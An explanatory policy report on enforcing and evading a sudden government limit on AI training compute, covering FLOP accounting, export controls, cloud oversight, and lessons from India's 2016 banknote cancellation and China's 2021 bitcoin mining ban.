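# Sudden limits on AI compute: how they are enforced and how they are evaded

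## What a sudden limit on compute is and what it has to do

A sudden limit on compute is a government restriction on the chips that train and run advanced AI systems, or on what people do with those chips. It takes effect before the holders can adjust and before the government has a register of who holds the chips. Compute is the processing capacity used to make and run an AI system, and regulators are drawn to it because outsiders can count it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide mechanism for halting the largest AI training projects. It treats compute as an indirect but practical stand-in for risk that a government can act on before a dangerous system exists.

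Suppose a government announces at midnight that nobody in the country may train an AI model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The figure comes from the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). In Europe, crossing that threshold brings extra duties, not a ban. By morning the order is in force, but the officials responsible for it do not know how many suitable chips the country holds, where they are, or who is renting them this week. They also do not know which training projects began before midnight or how close each has come to the limit.

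Officials can learn some of this by calling the cloud companies that rent chips to many AI developers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies could probably distinguish a large training job from other work, and estimate its size, using billing and technical data that they mostly hold already. When a developer uses its own data centre, there is no outside provider to call, so officials must take the developer's word or inspect the site.

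*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. The sites that Epoch has identified house only 15 percent of the total. An outsider can therefore find out who owns most of these chips, but not where most of them are. A government should be able to locate a larger share of the chips in its own country, because it can demand customs papers and electricity bills, and because Epoch looked only for large sites. It would need time to collect those records.

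### Chips, training runs and their units

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, and the usual reference point is Nvidia's H100. A cluster is a group of such chips wired together to work on one job. Large clusters fill data centres with tens of thousands of chips or more. Training is making or improving a model by repeatedly passing examples through it and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The same chips can do both, so a building full of H100s may serve a chatbot one day and train a new model the next, with no difference visible from outside.

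A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. The speed of a chip or cluster is a separate quantity, FLOP per second, and the two are as different as the length of a journey and the speed of the car. The European Commission (2025), in its guidance to AI developers, connects them with a simple product:

**size of run = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds**

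One model in the Commission's guidance took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, or about 1.33 billion chip-seconds. The Commission assumes that each chip achieved half its peak of 989 trillion operations per second. The total is therefore roughly 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP (the Commission gives 6.5 × 10²³), about a fifteenth of what the midnight order allows.

By the same formula and assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days, and 1,000 would need nearly eight months. A legal cap on total FLOP covers both clusters, but an inspector who looks only for large clusters will miss the smaller one.

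These totals are estimates. The operator knows what share of peak performance the machines achieved, but an outsider has to guess. The Commission accepts figures that are accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith and still be over the threshold. Officials who can see the model's design as well as the machines can also estimate the total a second way. Most large language models are dense, meaning that every parameter is used in every step. For these models, the total is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the developer trains the model. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. If the two methods give very different totals for the same run, somebody has left something out.

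Which compute counts toward the total depends partly on definitions. The Commission includes compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples the developer discarded, but excludes exploratory experiments that only added to the staff's knowledge. It also excludes the training of an older "parent" model from which a developer distils a new one. Choices like these can determine whether the same work falls above or below a threshold, and an order drafted in a hurry may leave them unsettled.

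Two further units describe hardware rather than runs. H100-equivalents express a collection of different chips as the number of H100s that would do the same work. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. Total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export controls, is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Under the US regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual scores.

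A chip that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can do about twice as many operations per second, but its TPP stays the same because TPP is weighted by bit length. Under the Commission's guidance, every operation counts equally whatever its precision, so the FLOP total for the same hours on the same chip would roughly double. A limit in TPP is therefore not interchangeable with a limit in FLOP, even after careful conversion.

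### Five things a rule can limit

The first candidate is the sale of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, acts mainly at this stage. In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), BIS announced that it would review licence applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. According to the law firm Pillsbury, BIS had previously presumed it would refuse such applications, and the new policy covers only chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a limited memory speed.

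A rule can also govern where chips go. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, set country-by-country limits on the chips that some approved data-centre operators could receive, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

Rented access needs its own rule because a customer can use a chip from another continent without taking delivery of it. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It reversed that position in November 2026 with a rule that requires licences for chips in data centres abroad that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China and certain other countries. That threshold is about 750 H100s, according to a count reported in The Vanguard USA's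 *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The midnight order in the example limits the training run itself. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals for international agreements that would do the same. The thresholds for an outright ban range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference, although the people proposing them broadly agree on the aim.

Finally, a government can restrict electricity or buildings, though there are few real examples of this for AI. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. This is not yet a limit, but a government that wanted to ration power to data centres would need the same figures.

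The choice among these matters a great deal when a limit is imposed without notice. Controls on sale and location affect chips only when they are sold or moved, so on their own they don't limit the chips already installed. A ban on training runs applies to installed chips at once, but a training run can't be seen from outside the building. Cutting the power is quick and easy to confirm, but it stops chatbots along with the forbidden training runs. A government that has to act quickly will probably need more than one of the five.

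### The enforcer's three jobs

Someone has to enforce the rule, whatever it limits. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to be used to break the rule must be supervised, and they derive three jobs from it. The enforcer must prevent misuse of supervised chips, ensure that newly made chips go to supervised sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

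They consider misuse at supervised sites manageable. Inspectors, cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work can each expose a forbidden job, and the enforcer can shut the site down if doubt remains. They also consider new chips manageable because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Hidden chips are the weak point because smaller sites are harder to detect.

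Their analysis explicitly covers only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or sovereignty. It also assumes that states enter an agreement deliberately and that most existing chips come under supervision through declarations made on entry. A limit imposed overnight has no such declaration stage, so on the first day every chip in the country is undeclared, and enforcers cannot tell a company that plans to declare next week from one that never will. Suddenness therefore hurts the search for hidden chips more than any other task, because the search has to start with the whole national stock instead of the chips left over after declarations.

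The company-by-company tally does not assign an owner to some 4.5 million of the chips in Epoch's count. Many of them surely belong to ordinary firms that a government could identify with a little effort. But by the formula above, 10,000 H100s (about 0.2 percent of 4.5 million) are enough to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in under a month.

A sudden limit also weakens supervision of declared chips, mostly because the enforcer lacks people and equipment. Installing cameras and training inspectors takes time, so in the first weeks the enforcer may have few options between trusting a site and switching it off. Control of new chips suffers least, because the same few factories make them before and after the order. The difficulty is with chips already in warehouses and on aircraft. BIS faced this problem in November 2026 and gave shipments under way 30 days to arrive under the old terms, according to WilmerHale.

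Imposing a limit without warning still has some merit. If a government announces a limit six months ahead, every chip holder can use that time to buy more chips, move them or finish a training run early. The government can use the time to build a register, but the register would include only the chips people choose to disclose. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address the empirical question of whether a sudden or an announced limit leaves fewer chips hidden.

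### How people get round a limit

When most people think of evasion, they picture diversion, the illegal movement of controlled chips to a forbidden place or user. But there are also three ways a limit can fail when hardly anyone breaks it.

An **exemption** is a use, holder, quantity or period that the rule does not restrict. The AI Diffusion Rule required no licence for small chip orders, such as those from universities and research organisations, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Such exemptions spare people the rule was never meant for, but others can evade the rule by making themselves qualify, for instance by splitting a large order into small ones.

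**Substitution** means getting what a rule is meant to restrict in a way the rule does not cover. Chinese companies that could not import the best Nvidia chips rented computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia that had them, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule restricted hardware, so the companies could still get the computation they wanted by renting it.

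**Enforcement drift** is the change in what a rule means in practice as licences, staffing, priorities and politics change. In May 2025 the head of BIS told his officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half before the agency formally withdrew it. Drift is harder to notice than the other two because the only signs may be fewer inspections or more generous licences, with no new text.

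### Why the question is live in late 2026

Calls for limits on AI development now come from governments and AI companies as well as campaigners. In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification for the most advanced models (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States and China, where a limit would matter most, did not sign. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would agree not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their systems. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but he did not name a starting value (do Rosario, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, 2026). An enforcer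 would need access to a model to check its perplexity, which is one reason to keep counting chips as well.

The closest thing to the midnight order is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September. According to *A Look At The Facts*, from the newsletter AI Central, it would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety standards. If it had passed, the pause would have begun before the agency had written any standards. *A Look At The Facts* listed no cosponsors and described the bill as unlikely to advance that session.

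## Two earlier overnight bans: India's banknotes and China's bitcoin mines

No government has yet halted AI training overnight, so evidence on how people respond to such an order has to come from other bans, two of which are fairly close. In November 2016, India cancelled most of its paper money with less than four hours' notice. In May and June 2021, China told its bitcoin miners, then the largest group in the world, to switch off their machines.

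### India cancels its banknotes

Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced in an unscheduled television address at 8:15 p.m. on 8 November 2016 that the 500 and 1,000 rupee notes, worth about $7.50 and $15, would stop being legal tender at midnight. New 500 and 2,000 rupee notes would replace them. The government later told the Supreme Court that the old notes made up ₹15.4 trillion of the ₹17.97 trillion in circulation, or 86 percent, according to BloombergQuint's *Rs 5 Lakh Crore In New Currency In Circulation* (2016).

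The Ministry of Finance (2016) said the ban was meant to stop counterfeit notes from financing terrorism and to eliminate "black money", which is income hidden from the tax authorities. Ministers soon added two more aims, a shift to digital payment and a larger tax base, according to *The Great Indian Demonetization* (Lahiri, 2019).

The central bank's board approved the plan only hours before the broadcast, despite its members' doubts. According to Lahiri, they pointed out that most people do not keep undeclared wealth in cash. They also found a mistake in the government's argument that the supply of the two notes, up 76 and 108 percent in five years, had grown much faster than the economy, up 30 percent. The 30 percent was adjusted for inflation, but the figures for the notes were not. Without that adjustment, the economy had grown by more than 80 percent.

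Holders had until 30 December to hand in their notes. The Reserve Bank of India's instructions to banks, *Withdrawal of Legal Tender Character of existing ₹500/- and ₹1000/- Bank Notes* (2016), let a person with proof of identity swap up to ₹4,000 (about $60) at a bank counter. Anything above that had to go into an account. Deposits were capped at ₹50,000 for customers whose identity checks the bank had not completed, and unlimited for everyone else. Holders could also pay notes into someone else's account if that person authorised it. Withdrawals were limited much more tightly, to ₹20,000 a week at the counter and ₹2,000 a day from a machine.

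The same instructions required every bank to report by 1 p.m. on 10 November how many of the old notes it had held at the close of business on the 8th. The central bank therefore had a record of the banks' own holdings within two days, but it could learn what the public held only as people brought their notes in.

To keep the plan secret, officials had printed few replacement notes in advance, and usable currency fell by 75 percent overnight, according to Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues in *Cash and the Economy*. Banks paid out ₹4.3 trillion in valid notes between 10 November and 7 December, according to the Reserve Bank of India, but the public had handed in about ₹12 trillion by 9 December, according to Jacob (2016) in *Have Higher Deposits Defeated Modi Govt's War On Black Money Via Demonetisation*. Many of the new notes were also hard to spend, because the first to arrive were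 mostly 2,000 rupee notes and few sellers could give change for them.

### Three days of exemptions become five weeks

An order from the Government of India (2016) kept the old notes valid until 11 November for certain payments, so that people could still buy medicine and get to work. These included treatment at government hospitals, rail and bus tickets, and purchases at milk booths. The finance ministry's list also included petrol stations, airline counters at airports, and crematoria.

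Three days was far too short given how slowly the new notes were arriving, so the government extended the exemptions several times. On 24 November it extended them to 15 December and changed their terms (Press Information Bureau, *Central Government takes various decisions relating to certain operational aspects*, 2016). From then on they covered only the 500 rupee note. The government added school fees and mobile phone credit, each with its own ceiling, and limited purchases at co-operative stores to ₹5,000 at a time. A week later it announced that petrol stations and airline counters would lose their exemption, on the grounds that they could take cards (Press Information Bureau, 2016). Rail and bus tickets followed on 10 December, according to TaxHeal (2016).

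The other rules changed just as often. The limit on swapping notes rose from ₹4,000 to ₹4,500, then fell to ₹2,000, and on 24 November the government ended exchanges at bank counters. Lahiri counts 57 circulars from the Reserve Bank between 9 November and 31 December, more than one a day.

Even the final deadline had exceptions. Indians who had been abroad could hand in notes until the end of March 2017, or the end of June if they lived abroad, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Currency Management*. About 77,000 people applied and roughly two-thirds qualified. The government later made separate rules for notes seized by police and for notes that banks and post offices had accepted before the deadline but not yet passed on. These late exceptions had little effect on the total because 97 percent of the notes were already back by the end of December, according to Chodorow-Reich and colleagues,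 who used the central bank's internal records.

### How hoarders used other people and exempt businesses

Anyone with a large amount of undeclared cash would attract the tax authorities by depositing it all, but the cash would become worthless if they kept it. The government had said it would not question deposits of up to ₹250,000, NDTV reported, so cash divided among enough people could pass for ordinary savings.

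Ten days into the ban the finance ministry warned that it could prosecute anyone who lent out a bank account for this purpose (Press Information Bureau's *Strict Action against Tax Evaders using other persons' Bank Accounts* (2016)). NDTV noted reports that some account holders were receiving rewards. Four days later the Reserve Bank of India issued a second warning, *Exchange Facility* (2016), which mentioned Jan Dhan accounts, basic accounts from a scheme to give every household a bank account. Finance ministry sources told Eastern Mirror that about ₹210 billion had gone into these accounts since the ban. There were 240 million of them, so the average deposited per account was under ₹900. The total was also less than 1.5 percent of the cancelled money, so although borrowed Jan Dhan accounts were a real problem, they can explain only a small part of what came back.

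Railway ticket counters accepted old notes and gave refunds on cancelled tickets, so people could turn old money into new by booking trips they didn't plan to take. Zee News' *Railways say, no cash refund for tickets booked between Nov 9-11* describes people in Mumbai booking waitlisted first-class seats on some of India's longest routes, with return tickets for six costing ₹81,000. By 10 November the Ministry of Railways' *Commercial Circular No. 59 of 2016* (2016) had stopped cash refunds of ₹10,000 or more on newly bought tickets. The ministry lowered the threshold to ₹5,000 for tickets booked from 16 November, according to a notice reposted by scrrailnews (2016). Misuse may not have been the only reason for the limits, since the Press Trust of India, in Business Standard's *No cash refund for train ticket cancellations*, attributed the change in refunds to a shortage of small notes and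 crowds at the counters.

Petrol stations were harder to deal with, because their owners had a legitimate reason to bank large amounts of old notes. A tax inspector who looked only at the deposit could not tell whether the notes came from sales or from a friend's hoard. The tax department's report on Operation Clean Money, its 2017 review of suspicious deposits, had a separate heading for unexplained deposits by petrol stations, alongside jewellers, traders and building contractors, according to the contents list on TaxGuru. Petrol station owners were also among the 60,000 depositors the department picked out for further investigation, according to Dhasmana's *Note ban effect*.

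### Why a 99 percent return rate was a failure

A banknote is a debt that the central bank owes to whoever holds it. If the holder never returns a cancelled note, the debt disappears and the holder loses that amount. The government was counting on this. Attorney General Mukul Rohatgi told a reporter for Deccan Chronicle's *Black money pegged at Rs 4 lakh crore* that he expected people to return ₹11 to 12 trillion and keep back ₹3 to 4 trillion. The unreturned notes would be the black money, and the state could write off the debt they represented.

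Even with night shifts and leased machines, the Reserve Bank did not finish counting the returned notes until its annual report for 2017-18. People had returned ₹15,311 billion of the ₹15,418 billion, or 99.3 percent, according to Scroll.in's *Over 99% of banned notes in circulation before demonetisation have been returned*. Factly calculates a nearly identical 99.16 percent from the number of notes the government reported to parliament. By the Reserve Bank's figures, the public did not return ₹107 billion, about 3 percent of what Rohatgi had expected, and some of those notes must have been lost.

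The ban destroyed almost no undeclared wealth, either because tax evaders held little cash to begin with, as the central bank's board had suspected, or because they held a lot and found ways to deposit it. The return rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and both are probably partly true.

The government could have predicted this. India had cancelled large notes twice before, and according to Lahiri the public returned 94 percent of them in 1946 and 86 percent in 1978. He estimates that undeclared wealth amounted to at least half of a year's GDP, while the notes cancelled in 2016 were worth about a tenth of GDP. If 10 to 15 percent of the notes had not been returned, in line with past experience, the state would have captured only 2 to 3 percent of undeclared wealth. Cancelling notes also does not stop people from hiding future income.

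### Taxes, digital payments and the economic cost

Defenders of the policy reasonably reply that money in a bank account leaves a trail. A minister told parliament that the tax department had obtained explanations covering 1.3 million accounts with ₹2.9 trillion in cash deposits, and that data analysis had turned up a further 556,000 cases, according to TaxTMI. In searches of nearly 900 groups of taxpayers, the targets admitted to ₹164 billion in undisclosed income (ABCAUS's *Modus operandi for conversion of unaccounted cash during Operation Clean Money*). This was more than the value of the notes that never came back, although it was income admitted, not tax collected. The trail also took a long time to follow. India's state auditor examined problem cases in tax assessment almost ten years later, and a significant number still concerned the year of the ban (CAG 2026).

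The effect is hard to find in the national tax figures. Lahiri sees no sharp rise in the number of people filing returns in the year of the ban. The number rose faster in the following two years, but India introduced a national sales tax in 2017, and he cannot separate its effect from the ban's. Direct taxes came to 6.7 and 6.9 percent of GDP in 2018 and 2019, within their range since 2010. He calls these findings tentative because he had only three years of data.

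The evidence for the claim about digital payment is stronger. Data from Chodorow-Reich and colleagues show that in the median district, payments through one e-wallet company had roughly doubled by December 2016 and tripled by June 2017. Some of that growth would have happened anyway. Lahiri finds that the number of digital transactions across India jumped and stayed high while their total value kept to its earlier trend, which suggests that people had started to use cards and phones for small purchases. But they did not give up cash, and by March 2018 slightly more of it was in circulation than before the ban.

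The best estimate of the economic damage comes from the uneven delivery of new notes. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues calculated how much currency each of about 540 districts had in December 2016 as a share of what it had before the ban. The median district had 42 percent, but a tenth of districts had 70 percent or more. They compared these figures with a household employment survey and with satellite measurements of light at night, which also pick up small businesses that official statistics miss. Output differed by about 4 percentage points between a district near the bottom of the range and one near the top.

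That is far smaller than the gap in cash, around 50 points, because people switched to cards, bought on credit or persuaded shopkeepers to take the old notes. Adding up the districts, the researchers conclude that the shortage cut India's growth that quarter by at least 2 percentage points. The loss could be larger, they say, because even well-supplied districts sold less to neighbours that were short of cash. The effect faded over the next few months as new notes arrived.

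This method works only if the Reserve Bank distributed the new notes more or less at random, and Lahiri is not sure it did. The bank had a distribution plan and might naturally have sent more cash to places reporting trouble. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues argue that too few officials knew of the ban beforehand to plan with any precision, and that the bank began adjusting deliveries only in early 2017. They also find no sign that the worst-hit districts were already following a different trend before the ban. Another study that Lahiri reviews avoids the problem by comparing households with and without bank accounts. Those without accounts, who were unlikely to be the tax evaders the government was targeting, made up 17 percent of the total and consumed 2 to 7 percent less in December 2016.

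R. Venkataramani, a later attorney general, argued before the Supreme Court that missing its original aim would not make the policy invalid, Bar and Bench reported. He may well be right in law, but that doesn't help a government decide whether to ban another good in the same way.

### China switches off its bitcoin mines

In bitcoin mining, specialised machines compete to guess a valid answer, making trillions of guesses a second. Whoever finds one adds the next block of transactions to the bitcoin ledger and earns new coins. The combined speed of all the machines is called the network's hashrate. Electricity is the main running cost, so miners had gathered in Chinese regions where it was cheap, such as coal-rich Xinjiang and, in the rainy season, Sichuan with its hydropower.

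On 21 May 2021 a financial stability committee of China's State Council said it would crack down on bitcoin mining and trading. It gave no details, but the provinces supplied them over the next month. Qinghai and part of Xinjiang ordered closures on 9 June. On 18 June Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within two days. The order was easier to enforce because officials there already had a list and a large mine cannot run without a large electricity supply. In September the central government banned new mines nationwide and ordered existing ones to be phased out.

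The best-known record of what happened next comes from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance. In its data, China's share of the world's hashrate was already falling before the ban, from about three-quarters in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021. The recorded share was zero in July and August 2021, but it was back at 22 percent in September and still about 21 percent in January 2022.

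Miners could not have moved a fifth of the world's mining machines back into China in a month. Cambridge's method of locating miners offers a better explanation. Most miners join pools, which combine their guesses and share out the rewards. A few pools, covering about a third of the network, tell Cambridge how much of their hashrate comes from each country, and Cambridge assumes that the rest of the network looks similar. The pools judge each miner's location by internet address, so a miner in Sichuan who connects through a server in Germany is counted as German.

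Part of the fall was real. Anyone can estimate the total hashrate from how quickly new blocks appear, and miners don't affect that estimate by using a foreign internet address. The total roughly halved between mid-May and early July 2021, so many Chinese machines must have shut down. The reported fall to zero is much less believable. Cambridge believes that a good number of miners kept working behind foreign servers and hid less carefully once the first wave of enforcement had passed. If so, the sharp drop makes the ban look more complete than it was, and the September rebound partly reflects miners who had never stopped and were now visible again. The true low point was above zero, but nobody can recover it from these figures.

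Many machines did go abroad, mainly to the United States, Kazakhstan and Russia, but country shares of the network's computing power exaggerate how fast this happened. Between April and August 2021 the American share rose from about 17 to 35 percent and Kazakhstan's from 8 to 18 percent. If China's 46 percent had disappeared and no machines had moved, those shares would still have risen to about 31 and 15 percent because the total was smaller. The recovery of the network's total computing power to about its pre-ban level by the end of 2021 is better evidence of relocation and new investment.

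Mining inside China never stopped. In late 2025 Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor, put the country's share of the world's bitcoin mining at about 14 percent, the third largest. This is an estimate too, and it is most likely to miss hidden miners. China pushed out most of a large industry, which may be all its leaders wanted. The same policy would have done almost nothing for a government trying to reduce the total amount of mining in the world.

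### What the two bans suggest about chips

India's exemptions let people evade the banknote ban because those who had exemptions could use them on behalf of others, which mattered more than the size of each allowance. An exemption for university chips would have the same weakness if a university could run a job for an outside company and report it as its own research.

Indians who switched from banknotes to cards did what their government wanted and also reduced the ban's damage. Chinese bitcoin miners who moved to Kazakhstan kept doing what their government had meant to end, but in a place where the ban didn't apply. An AI developer who rents chips abroad is in much the same position as those miners.

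Changes in enforcement were easy to follow in India, where the government published every one. In China, the written rules became stricter in September 2021, the same month that the country's measured share of bitcoin mining jumped. Anyone reading only the regulations would have thought the ban was tightening.

Neither case is a complete guide to limits on AI compute. Indians queued to hand in their cancelled banknotes because the notes became useless once shopkeepers refused them. A banned chip still computes as well as it did before, so its owner has much less reason to come forward. Bitcoin differs because outsiders can continuously estimate the network's total computing power, and no single miner can falsify that estimate. AI training has no such public total. If a government ordered a halt and the declared chips stopped running, it would have no comparable figure for estimating how many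 others were still in use.

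## What makes a resource easy to verify, and how compute differs from cash

There is no public total for AI training, so an enforcer has to work from the traces that chips leave when people buy, house and run them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists five properties that make compute a good point of control. Advanced AI requires it, and large sites are detectable. A government can withhold chips much more easily than data or algorithms, which people can copy. Compute is also measurable, and few companies have enough of it to build the most advanced systems.

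These are good reasons to regulate chips instead of data or algorithms. They are less help to an inspector standing outside a data centre who wants to know whether the work inside is legal. A fuller test of whether an authority can verify a limit on something needs seven questions:

- Can officials count the units and tell them apart? If not, nobody will notice when some go missing.
- Are there few makers and few holders? Officials can question 50 companies in a week, but not 50 million households.
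- Does possession or use leave a sign that someone other than the holder can see?
- Does a forbidden use look different from a permitted one?
- Does the thing wear out? If it does, and the holder cannot replace it, a hidden stock shrinks without any help from inspectors.
- Can someone use it from afar? If so, finding the thing doesn't tell officials who is benefiting from it.
- Can the authority disable it remotely?

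### Seven resources compared

In the table below, weapons-usable nuclear material means highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. Model weights are the parameters of a finished AI model, saved as a file.

| Resource | Countable and distinct | Few makers and holders | Visible sign | Forbidden use looks different | Wears out | Usable from afar | Remote shut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
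| Banknotes | Yes, but nobody records who holds which | One maker, millions of holders | No | Rarely | Slowly | No | Yes, by decree |
| Bank deposits | Yes, in the bank's books | Few banks, millions of customers | Yes, to the bank | Sometimes, from the pattern of payments | No | Yes | Yes, by freezing the account |
| Gold | Only until someone melts it | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Weapons-usable nuclear material | By weight, with some error | Yes, mostly states | Production yes, storage hardly | Only to inspectors | Not in a human lifetime | No | No |
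| AI chips | Yes | Few makers, many holders | Large sites yes, small ones hardly | Not from outside | Within years | Yes | Not for most chips already sold |
| Hours of rented compute | Yes, on the bill | Few large providers, many customers | Yes, to the provider | Size yes, purpose often not | At once | Yes | Yes, by the provider |
| Model weights | No, copies are identical | Few makers, any number of holders | Not until someone runs them | Hardly | No | Yes | Not once copied |

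Gold is about as hard to verify as a physical resource can be, because anyone with a furnace can melt two stamped bars into one unmarked bar, and the gold will keep in a cellar for centuries.

Nuclear material lasts just as well for practical purposes, and a few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb. Inspectors can still enforce limits because the material is hard to make. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that reactors, reprocessing plants and enrichment plants are typically large, few, slow and difficult to disguise. Turning the finished material into a weapon is a small job that a military base can do quickly and pass off as ordinary explosives testing. A ban on producing the material is therefore much easier to verify than a ban on building the bomb.

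AI chips, like nuclear material, are made in conspicuous factories but are easy to hide in small amounts. Chips are easier to account for, though, because they come in whole units. Inspectors at a nuclear plant have to weigh and sample powders and liquids, which always leaves some error. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that would give each advanced chip a unique identifier and track it from the factory to its destruction. The paper presents the registry as feasible in the near term and compares it to nuclear material accountancy.

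Chips also fail and become outdated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that the compute used to train the most advanced models has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. At that rate, a hidden cluster big enough to train a leading model today would have a sixteenth of the capacity needed to train one in two years. But obsolescence helps enforcement only while leading models keep growing, and a successful halt would stop that growth. Under a fixed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, old chips could still be used to exceed the limit until they break.

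Model weights are the hardest resource in the table to verify. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so the owner may never know. Once many people have copies, an authority can control only the chips needed to run the model. A limit on training imposed after a developer releases the weights cannot undo the release.

### Why banned notes come in and banned chips stay out

People returned India's cancelled notes because the notes were worthless to anyone who kept them. The government already had a figure for how many were in circulation, so it could subtract the number returned to find how many were still missing.

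The owner of a banned chip can keep using it, but may lose the right to sell it openly, and perhaps the maker's repairs and software support. Heim and Egan (2023) told BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that no mechanism exists to alter or halt a chip's use after export.

Engineers could make chips more like banknotes by designing them to stop working without a regularly renewed licence code. Owners would then have to come forward to renew it. Koopmanschap and Barten find this kind of licensing in several existing proposals. It would do little to help enforce an order that took effect immediately. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects sophisticated on-chip checks to take a few years to develop and to reach enough of the world's chips.

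Until then, a government that wants holders to come forward has to give them a reason. India offered full face value for every note. A government could likewise offer to buy banned chips at the market price, or let declared chips keep doing permitted work. Either offer would probably appeal to a company with spare hardware and no interest in breaking the rule, and least to someone in the middle of a forbidden training run.

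Records are also worse for chips than for cash. Manufacturers' sales records could provide a rough equivalent of the central bank's figure for notes in circulation, but only for the whole world. Owners resell chips and ship them across borders, so the number in one country on a given night has to come from customs records and the holders' own accounts.

In most other ways, chips are much easier for an enforcer to find than cash. The 10,000 H100s that could break the midnight order in about 23 days would cost $300 million, at an assumed price of $30,000 each, and draw about 10 megawatts day and night. The same sum in $100 bills weighs about three tonnes and fits in a lorry. The buyer of the chips must deal with one of a few suppliers or their resellers, find a building with a large power connection and install cooling equipment. Each step involves people whom an enforcer can later question.

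Smaller clusters have less of this advantage. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. A thousand H100s would cost $30 million on the same assumption and draw 1 megawatt, like many ordinary industrial buildings. They would need nearly eight months for the same training run, but they would be much closer to a lorry full of banknotes in how hard they are to find from outside.

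### Can cloud providers keep the books as banks do?

Bank deposits are the resource in the table that authorities track best. A deposit is an entry in a bank's books, so nobody can move it without the bank making a record, and a court can have it frozen the same day. Rented compute is similar because a customer gets an hour on a provider's chips only if the provider allots it, and the provider meters that hour for billing.

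Heim and Egan argued that renting out a chip allows more control than selling it. A seller can check the first buyer but has no control over later ones. A provider can check the customer's identity throughout the contract, see how much computing the customer uses and cut off access at any time. They recommended that providers run "know your customer" checks, like those used by banks, on anyone using more than a set amount of compute. They also advised against barring whole countries from renting, partly because the government could cut off access later if a danger appeared.

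In October 2023, a US executive order directed the Commerce Department to make providers report large training runs by foreign customers. The department's draft rule would have required the customer's name, address, source of payment and internet address, according to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Even if compute providers had to identify every customer, they would know less than banks do in some respects. A bank may not know what a payment is for, but it knows who received it, and investigators can follow the money from one account to the next. A computing job has no recipient, and the provider often sees little more than how many chips ran and for how long.

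This is partly by design. Lu describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys. The companies also sell confidential computing, which runs the work inside a sealed part of the hardware that the provider's staff cannot look into. Billing data still shows the size of the job but not whether the customer is training a language model or simulating the weather, although the pattern of use may give clues.

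Lu argues that this division matters in American constitutional law too. A rule requiring providers to hand over usage figures would probably survive a challenge. Forcing them to open encrypted data might be an unreasonable search, and ordering them to write decryption tools might be compelled speech. The Commerce Department's draft ran into this problem because it applied to models with certain dangerous capabilities and did not explain how a provider would recognise such a model. A limit set as a quantity of compute avoids most of this problem, because the provider can apply it using the customer's bill.

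Customers can also divide a large job among several providers so that none of them sees the whole. Heim and Egan call this "structuring", the bankers' term for the equivalent trick with cash. They suggest that providers report customers who come close to the threshold and compare customer lists using private set intersection. This cryptographic method lets two companies find the customers they share without showing each other the rest. They also want the Commerce Department to collect totals for each region every six months, so that a surge of small jobs from one country would stand out. Comparing records is easier for banks, which already settle payments with one another, than for cloud companies, which have no reason to do it until a government gives them one.

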